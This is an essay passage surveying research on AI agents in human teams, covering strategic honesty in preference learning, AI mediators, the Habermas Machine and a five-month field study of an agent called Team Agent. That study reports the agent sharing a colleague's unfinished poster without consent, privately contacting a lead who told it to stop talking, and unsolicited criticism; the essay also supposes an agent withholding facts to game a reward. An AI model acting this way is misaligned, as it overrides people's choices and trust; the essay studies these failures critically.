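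A robot that watches people choose honestly learns what each of them likes best, but not by how much. If two people choose silence and Ana chooses speech, the robot can't tell that Ana cares three times as much as either of the others. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people the resulting loss can keep growing for as long as the robot acts, even if everyone chooses perfectly and honestly.

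They also propose a partial remedy, which is to make lying expensive. Suppose people operate the robot themselves for $T$ rounds each and get the benefit of what they choose, after which the robot adopts the most popular choice. Anyone who pretends to like another option has to live with it in the meantime. Honesty is then everyone's best strategy if

$$T > \frac{2C}{\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on what a favourite option is worth to anyone and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap between a favourite and the next best. With $C = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a little over 12 rounds are enough. But this assumes that the robot then acts only once. If it acts 100 times, there is 100 times as much to gain from fooling it, and by the same reasoning people would need about 1,200 rounds.

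In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) again have people do some of the work before the robot takes over. With the paper's "collegial" inference method, honesty is everyone's best strategy, even when there are more than two possible outcomes and no one person dictates the choice.

An agent in a chat rarely sees teammates give something up to show what they prefer. Ben loses nothing by giving a message a thumbs-down, so an agent that learns from reactions is close to the case in which Gibbard's theorem applies.

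### When the assistant's information makes people less honest

An agent can also change what people are willing to tell each other. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen using a mathematical model, without data from real teams.

In one example, two regional managers may differ in both what they know and what they want. Each knows whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and each privately favours a stronger or milder response than headquarters does. An assistant knows the overall forecast, $\theta$, and announces all or part of it. The managers then report to each other through the assistant, which passes the reports on unchanged, and each chooses a plan. Each manager incurs one loss if their plan differs from what they want and another, weighted by $\gamma$, if the two plans differ from each other.

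In the simplest version, a manager who favours a strong response wants $\theta + 1$, and one who favours a mild response wants $\theta - 1$, in whichever direction local conditions require. When $\gamma = 0.2$, a manager's report shifts the colleague's plan by one sixth of what the colleague believes the manager wants.

Suppose the forecast is 1.1, so that a mild manager wants 0.1. An honest report shifts the colleague's plan by 0.02, which is 0.08 too little. If the manager pretends to favour a strong response, the colleague believes the target is 2.1 and shifts by 0.35, which is 0.25 too much. Honesty is better. With a forecast of 1.3, the mild manager wants 0.3. An honest report now falls short by 0.25, while the exaggerated one overshoots by only 0.08, so exaggeration pays. The general threshold is

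$$\mu_c = \frac{(1+\gamma)\beta}{h}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the private preferences and $h$ is how strongly the firm's target responds to the forecast. Here both are 1 and the threshold is 1.2. When the expected forecast is higher than that, colleagues can't believe what a manager says about preferences, though they can still believe reports about local conditions.

The firm may therefore do better by keeping the forecast vague. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast can be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.35. The best policy is for the assistant to give the exact figure unless it is between about 1.10 and 1.30, and then to say only that it is in that range. The average in this range is 1.2, just low enough for honest reports. If $\gamma$ is above about 0.41, however, the firm doesn't want the managers to learn each other's preferences, because each would adjust towards goals that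 the firm doesn't share. It then publishes the whole forecast and relies on the factual reports.

The policy that is best for the firm can hurt the managers. In the paper's formulas, the values from that example make the firm's expected loss about 0.2% lower than if the managers had talked without any forecast, but the managers' loss about 0.9% higher. This happens because forecasts above 1.30 end honest reporting of preferences, and the managers value being accommodated more than the firm does. These effects are small, but they are larger when managers may want to move in the opposite direction from headquarters and coordination matters a lot ($\gamma = 0.9$). In that case, a policy designed for the firm lowers its loss by about 4.9% and raises the managers' by about 3.7%, compared with publishing everything.

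If the managers can refuse the assistant, the firm may have to change its policy to win them over. Among the policies that Sinchaisri and Wang consider for this case, the firm does this by being vague over a wider range. The workers wouldn't always choose more transparency.

The order in which the assistant and the managers share information also matters. Suppose the forecast lies between 0 and 2 and the assistant reveals only whether it is in the upper or lower half. If the assistant announces "lower half" before the managers report, mild managers have a reason to lie even about local conditions. If it makes the same announcement after the managers report, they report those conditions honestly. An agent may therefore get more honest answers by asking for reports before sharing what it knows. All these results assume that people reason perfectly and settle into whichever pattern of honest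 or dishonest reporting suits the firm best, so a real team could behave differently.

### Mediators in simulated negotiations

Research on mediation studies agents among people whose goals openly conflict. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer argue over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and a mediator decided when to speak and what to say. A generic mediator had two simple prompts. A "socially intelligent" one looked for misperceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication before choosing a strategy.

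The main measure was the change in consensus, as scored by GPT-4.1, from the first ten turns to the last ten. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the mediator, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations each:

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
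| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The paper's main result is that its mediator outscored the generic one by 3.6 points when the parties competed. But when the parties avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Parties in that condition settle the easy topics first, and a mediator that raises the hard ones may be interrupting a strategy that works. Another possibility is that bringing hidden disagreements into the open helps later, which Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues mention when discussing why good interventions often precede a fall in consensus. The consensus score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

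The paper reports that the socially intelligent mediator was 77% faster, but this result is harder to interpret because the paper defines response latency as a number of turns and reports it in seconds.

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on ProMediate's scoring. Its automatic judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with two experts, while their own judge, which scores a topic only on turns that affect it, reached 0.82. They then built 40 scenarios from real disputes, keeping only those that ended in deadlock in all three trial runs without a mediator, and tested eight models as mediators in 4,800 simulated conversations. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap between the consensus the parties reached alone and full consensus. The average for all eight was 41.3% in commercial transactions but 16.6% in disputes within an organization, which are the most relevant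 to teams. The two models that responded fastest when consensus fell were among the three least successful overall.

*ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for mediation in legal disputes, criticizes earlier evaluations for focusing on outcomes. Consensus is also a questionable outcome to measure, because the parties agree just as much if Ana gives in because she is tired of arguing as if Ben persuades her. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure fairness or the parties' satisfaction.

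### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test with people used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK.

Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. This voting rule compares the statements in pairs and resolves cycles like the one above. Members ranked the best drafts, wrote critiques of the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

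An earlier version of the system scored how much each person would like a statement and combined the scores. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons for preferring rankings. It is doubtful whether how strongly different people feel can be compared, and scores invite people to exaggerate their likes and dislikes. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how widely groups endorsed its statements.

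Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when they held discussions without a mediator.

Accounts of how minorities fared differ because one measures how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions and the other measures how people's views changed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more weight than that. People's support still shifted more towards majority positions than minority ones, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation.

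The machine is little help in a factual dispute. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If two of three teammates want to turn over the 4, the machine might draft an excellent statement supporting that choice. It also writes only at fixed stages, so the study provides no evidence on when to intervene. Members still have to read and write a lot, which *Habermolt* (2026) tries to avoid by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

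### Whom should the agent serve?

In factual disputes, there is a strong case that the agent should serve the task outcome. Nath and Krishnaswamy found that rewarding simulated collaborators for agreeing often made them less accurate, so an agent that aims for harmony can leave the whole team agreeing on a wrong answer. But a team may not agree on what a good outcome is. A developer who scores suppliers by price has already decided the argument in Ben's favour. Even divided teams share some constraints, such as a budget or a legal deadline. It seems fair for the agent to look after those, but this leaves it with nothing to say about the questions that divide the team.

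An agent that follows the members' combined preferences can address those questions. But its answer depends on the rule for combining them, as the three verdicts on the reminder show, so whoever chooses the rule may be choosing the winner. An agent without an explicit rule still favours somebody through its training data or its threshold for speaking, and members can't dispute this hidden rule because they can't see it. With an explicit rule, members could choose it at the start of a project, before anyone knows whom it will help.

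Companies may prefer a third answer, that the agent serves whoever deployed it. The employer pays for the agent, is accountable for what it does, and may have obligations, such as safety rules, that a team would rather ignore. But the model by Sinchaisri and Wang shows that workers can end up worse off, and they can respond by sharing less information. In an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, reported in the working paper *Labor as Capital*, some participants watched a video explaining how data about their work can train AI. Of these, 41% then refused to share their past survey answers for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of those who saw a similar video without that explanation, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The experiment concerned the threat of replacement by AI, not a biased teammate, but an employer's agent also depends on workers' willingness to share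 information. That dependence gives employers a reason to restrain themselves only if employees can refuse without penalty and know whom the agent serves, which is already a subject of workplace disputes.

The remaining option is a neutral procedure, in which the agent invites quiet members to speak, summarizes and asks questions, but takes no side. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this. One person in a divisive political conversation received suggested messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed.

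Critics doubt that any procedure is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Simpler agents have the same problem, since they help a quiet member's side by inviting her to speak and help whoever is winning by staying silent. The best reply is that a procedure only has to be one that people with opposing interests would accept in advance, even if it doesn't affect them equally.

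These answers suit different conflicts. Once the agent has good evidence that a dispute is factual, it can reasonably be guided by the outcome and give little weight to the majority's wish to move on. When members disagree about goals, following a procedure they have accepted seems safer than relying on the agent's own estimate of how much they would gain. How much the agent should interrupt is partly a matter of individual taste, so private messages and personal settings can avoid some of these conflicts. The employer can set limits on all of this, provided it tells the team what they are.

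### Information that one member has not released

An agent that also talks to people privately may learn things that their teammates don't know. Suppose Chloe has told the agent that she is leaving in two months, and the group is about to choose a supplier that only she knows how to work with. Telling the others would help them make a better choice, but Chloe doesn't want the agent to tell them. The agent can't ask the group whether it should share the information without revealing it.

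The agent can ask Chloe for permission, or suggest that she raise the matter herself. It could also ask the group a general question, such as "Who would take over if Chloe were away?", but if it asks such questions only when it knows something, the others can work out why it is asking. Sinchaisri and Wang include this kind of inference in their model, in which people interpret each message in light of the rule that produced it. In one of their examples, the assistant reports a worker's strong preference only when the forecast is high, so anyone who gets the message can also infer the forecast. The agent could avoid the leak by asking who would take over for each member in every project, though this would take up some of everyone's time.

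Other secrets concern a person's bargaining position. Suppose Ben tells the agent in private that he would accept Ana's supplier if she insisted. The agent could keep this to itself and still use it to steer the group towards Ana's choice. Ben would then lose out because he was candid, and next time he would have a reason to say that he will never accept. The agent therefore has to promise not to use what people tell it against them, as well as not to repeat it.

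The mediators in SoCRATES avoid the problem because they see only the shared background and conversation, never the parties' private profiles, and OpenAI kept personal memory out of its group chats. But a mediator who hears both sides in private can notice a deal that neither would propose in front of the other, and these designs give that up. An agent could still use what it hears in private if it has consent. For example, it could ask Ben whether it may suggest Ana's supplier as its own idea, without revealing that he would accept it.

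## How do human teams change when an AI teammate speaks unprompted?

Ana, Ben and Chloe talk to each other as well as to the agent. If the agent always answers Ana first, Ben may stop answering her, which can harm the team in ways that don't affect which supplier it chooses. Researchers have started looking for such effects in laboratory groups and workplaces.

### An AI in place of a third student

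*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 teams of three undergraduates with 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, playing a teammate called "Clever Lamarr".

The researchers analysed the chats with a method introduced in *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), which describes each member's part in a conversation using six measures. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, summarizes what they found:

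| Measure | What it captures | Result in the AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a member says | The AI said the most |
| Internal cohesion | How closely a member's messages follow their own earlier ones | Highest for the AI |
| Newness | How much new information a member adds | Lowest for the AI |
| Communication density | How much meaning a member packs into the words | Lowest for the AI |
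| Responsivity | How closely a member's messages relate to what others have just said | Students responded less to each other |
| Social impact | How much others take up what a member says | Lower for students when the AI dominated |

Students in the AI teams also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status, and they felt less valued the more the AI dominated. The effects appeared early in the conversation. Graffius, a teamwork consultant, reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so his account doesn't show how they compare with the benefits in other experiments.

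The AI could write at most 50 tokens at a time, so it must have dominated by posting often rather than at length. The researchers didn't vary how much it spoke, so it's unclear whether it discouraged the students from talking or filled silences left by students who were already uncomfortable.

The AI teams also had one fewer person. If a student responds equally often to both teammates, all of those responses go to people in an all-human team, but only half do in a team with an AI, even if the student is just as interested in the remaining human teammate. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but comparing the AI teams with pairs of students who had no AI would address it more directly. The experiment shows what happened when an AI replaced a person, which may differ from what happens when an AI joins a complete team.

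The sample was small and came from one university, and the AI teams included only three men. Graffius also points out that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. The AI could have improved the students' decisions while making them feel less valued, or it could have made their decisions worse too.

Other research makes it less likely that the effect is limited to one weak model. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed how people dealt with each other, including their shared language, what they jointly paid attention to, and the group's cohesion. These effects appeared across different tasks and levels of AI quality. The changes may include improvements as well as harm.

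Eighteen minutes may also be too short to show how a team adapts. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 undergraduate teams through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, partly to find out whether students who accept an agent socially also think it is competent. Every team had one of two versions of the agent, so the study can't show how similar teams would have developed without an AI teammate.

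### Five months with Team Agent

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent in existing teams. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used Team Agent, which could post in group chats, comment on documents, file bugs, schedule meetings and message people privately. It acted both when asked and unprompted. It had a friendly persona and gave people feedback on how they spoke to each other.

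The Google researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. They deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the interviewers had no part in building the agent and did not give the developers the raw interviews.

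Many of the breakdowns involved unwritten working rules. Team Agent treated every file as current, so it flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One user said its comments "stole time away from a lot of developers" one morning. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it didn't distinguish between belonging to a team and doing the team's front-line work.

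The agent sometimes mistook healthy debate for conflict. When colleagues raised different points of view, it suggested that they meet, although one participant felt that "we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another pointed out that the suggestion creates an obligation, because someone then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

Users also disagreed about what kind of relationship they had with the agent. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such feedback stay private. This impressed one colleague, but another user was "freaked" out when the agent privately criticized the tone of a teammate's sarcastic joke. One person wanted an agent that would challenge people, while another thought only managers should give feedback.

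Trust depended partly on whether people felt they had chosen the agent. One participant described it as "thrust upon us" and said, "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Each team was supposed to keep a list of people who had opted in to private messages from the agent, but one user couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. A consent setting can fail if an administrator manages it without explaining it to everyone.

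Some users felt watched and moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. One thought the team might be using its main chat less. Another described a bystander effect: when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it, even if the reply was useless. The students also became less responsive, but here the possible harm is clear, because the person who asked gets no help. These are self-reports, and Qadri and colleagues didn't measure changes in how much teams talked.

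The same initiative sometimes helped. Team Agent persuaded two people who were monopolizing a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. When a technical lead asked it for an interesting design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and that had since got lost in the chat. The lead approved the design. One user called the agent a "lifesaver".

All of this happened at one company whose employees were used to experimenting with AI. Teams elsewhere might be less forgiving of an agent's mistakes, or might see fewer mistakes because they give the agent less access.

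### A correct link to an unfinished poster

One of Team Agent's mistakes was sharing a participant's work too early, rather than saying something false. The participant had put a draft poster in the team's folder but didn't want anyone to see it yet. When somebody asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and added, "I can't wait to show you guys." Team Agent then posted a link to the poster.

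The link was correct, relevant and prompt, and the agent had permission to open the file. Sharing the link would do well on many of the standards researchers use to judge interventions, but it was a mistake because the file's owner hadn't chosen to share it.

Unlike Chloe's plan to leave, the poster wasn't technically a secret, since it was already in the team's folder. A rule that lets the agent share anything the whole team can open would have allowed it to post the link. But the participant couldn't wait to show the poster, which suggested that they hadn't shown it yet. An agent could have noticed this and stayed silent, or asked the participant privately whether to post the link.

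Team Agent's developers prevented a different kind of leak by keeping private conversations out of the agent's context for group chats, but some users found that this made the agent less useful. One compared it with a program manager, who can act on what people say in private without repeating it. Stricter rules about sharing would prevent some mistakes but would also make the agent less useful. Another participant said even engineers couldn't always tell which information they should share broadly, so examples labelled by people might be inconsistent.

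### Experiments in which facilitation helped

Several controlled studies have found benefits from agents that speak unprompted. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups with a facilitator chose the right candidate more often. The facilitator made little difference to how many messages people exchanged with each other, how quickly they responded, or how unequally they divided the talking.

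Each candidate had six characteristics that only one group member knew about. Groups shared more of this information when the agent addressed everyone. For the best candidate, they mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six characteristics when it did, and 1.7 without the agent. When it wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, which wasn't significantly higher than without it. Yet privately assisted groups did just as well at choosing the right candidate, so sharing more information can't be the whole explanation.

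Some of the gain may have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the agent were more likely to vote unanimously. Suppose 65% of groups without the agent are unanimous and half of those are right, giving a success rate of 32.5%. If the agent raises the unanimous share to 90% and half of those are still right, the success rate rises to 45%, although the groups' judgement is no better. Members had been promised a bonus for a unanimous correct vote, so agreement was useful in this task. In a real hiring committee, an agent that wears down a dissenter could make the decision worse.

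A larger experiment found that groups shared information better but did not make significantly better decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. One city was best given all the group's facts, but the facts each member saw favoured another. Each group had no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

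GPT-4o increased the amount of information shared by getting the least active members to take part more. This did little harm to people's attitudes to the task, the group or the facilitator. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice. The groups apparently didn't share enough information, or didn't combine it well enough, to overcome their initial preference.

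People may also feel more included without speaking more equally. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies, with 204 and 675 participants, in which groups decided how to divide real money among charities. People felt more included and better coordinated with a language model as facilitator. But in the transcripts, participation was about as unequal as before, and people talked to each other slightly less. A quiet member may feel included because the facilitator mentions their point in a summary. The drop in discussion could be a loss, or the summary may have saved people some repetition.

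An agent can also help someone whose view is unpopular. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model acted as devil's advocate in groups with a junior member. One junior felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw little point in the extra mental effort if the decision would be the same. These comments suggest that a devil's advocate can be worth having even when it doesn't change the decision, though interviews can't show how common that is.

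Some benefits may depend on how an agent presents itself. DiPietro's *Working Alongside an AI 'Teammate' Encourages Participation from Women* reports a Cornell study in which an AI teammate with a female voice increased women's participation and productivity in male-dominated teams. The AI's presence seems to have made it easier for people to speak, which is nearly the reverse of the Irvine result.

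### Role, frequency, timing and consent

The agents' different roles are a plausible reason for the better results with facilitators. "Clever Lamarr" was a peer in a discussion between two students, while the facilitators joined complete groups and helped them share what they knew. A peer competes with people to come up with ideas, but a facilitator can invite Chloe to speak without offering its own answer. A supporting role doesn't guarantee a good reception, though, since Team Agent's attempts at mediation annoyed people.

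How often the agent speaks probably matters too, although there is no single safe rate. In Alsobay and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote to each five-person group every 90 seconds, and more often if people addressed it, with little harm to their attitudes. At that rate, it would have sent about 12 unprompted messages in an 18-minute discussion. But five people can keep a conversation going around an agent more easily than two can, and one agent message dominates a busy chat less than a quiet one.

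Timing could explain why only one facilitator improved decisions, but so could other differences between the experiments. Córdova and colleagues' agent spoke only when it expected to help, whereas GPT-4o followed a schedule. The first experiment also had smaller groups, an agent that could play devil's advocate, and a clearer standard for the right answer, since members knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

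Studies differ just as much in whether participants knowingly consented to work with an AI. Alsobay and colleagues told people about the facilitator before the discussion. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 224 university students thought they were working with "two other online students", but in 67 of the 97 groups one of the two was an AI with a supportive or contrarian persona. The students learned this afterwards. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) used the same two personas in a moral reasoning task.

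Hiding the AI lets researchers study the effect of its behaviour without people's opinions of AI affecting the results. But a company can't use those results to predict how employees will react to an agent they know about and didn't choose. Team Agent's users often judged the same behaviour differently depending on whether they had welcomed the agent, although people who like an agent may also be more willing to welcome it. Some teams started the agent on small, low-risk tasks and planned to give it more freedom as it proved reliable. The raised hand that many Jarvis users preferred gives people similar control over each message.

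The evidence best supports the explanation that people withdraw because the agent acts as a rival, speaks constantly and arrives uninvited. These experiments don't separate the three causes well enough to show which matters most.

### What a reward for accuracy leaves out

Suppose a developer compares two intervention policies. With the first, 60% of teams choose the right answer and members respond to each other 10 times on average. With the second, 58% of teams choose correctly and members respond to each other 30 times. A reward based on accuracy alone favours the first policy, and would do so even if members stopped responding to each other entirely.

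The developer could subtract a penalty for lost conversation:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \mu D$$

Here $D$ is the number of responses lost compared with the second policy, and $\mu$ is the penalty for losing one. The first policy loses 20 responses and gains 0.02 in accuracy, so the second policy is better if $\mu$ is above 0.001. Someone therefore has to decide whether gaining two percentage points of accuracy justifies losing 20 responses, which is partly a decision about whom the agent should serve.

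Rewarding an agent for the number of responses could also encourage it to withhold a fact so that people keep discussing it, or to restart a finished argument. In the charity study, a little less discussion may have been an improvement. Reports from members could help distinguish useful silence from withdrawal, but the same study shows that people can feel more included while participation stays unequal, so a developer would need to measure participation as well as collect reports.

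Some social effects would eventually reduce accuracy too. If Ben stops answering Ana because he assumes the agent will, the team may miss an error next month. A reward calculated over several months of work could include that loss, but a reward that ends with a single puzzle can't. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's penalty for interrupting doesn't solve this problem if it covers only the immediate harm from each message, because the damage may come from a habit that develops over many messages that each seemed worth sending.

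Performance measures can also miss some of a colleague's value. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it, though the experiment did not study unprompted interventions. A company that looked only at performance could conclude that the second person was unnecessary, even if that person taught their colleague something or would have supported them in the next dispute.

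Simulated teammates can't easily supply the missing information. Nath and Krishnaswamy rewarded their simulated collaborators for being right, and the reward didn't depend on whether a teammate answered them. Researchers could instruct a language model to act hurt or withdraw, but the agent would then learn from the researchers' guess about how people react. The poster example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A judge who saw only the chat might well have preferred the link to silence, and the training pair would have taught the agent to post it unless the poster's owner had corrected the label.
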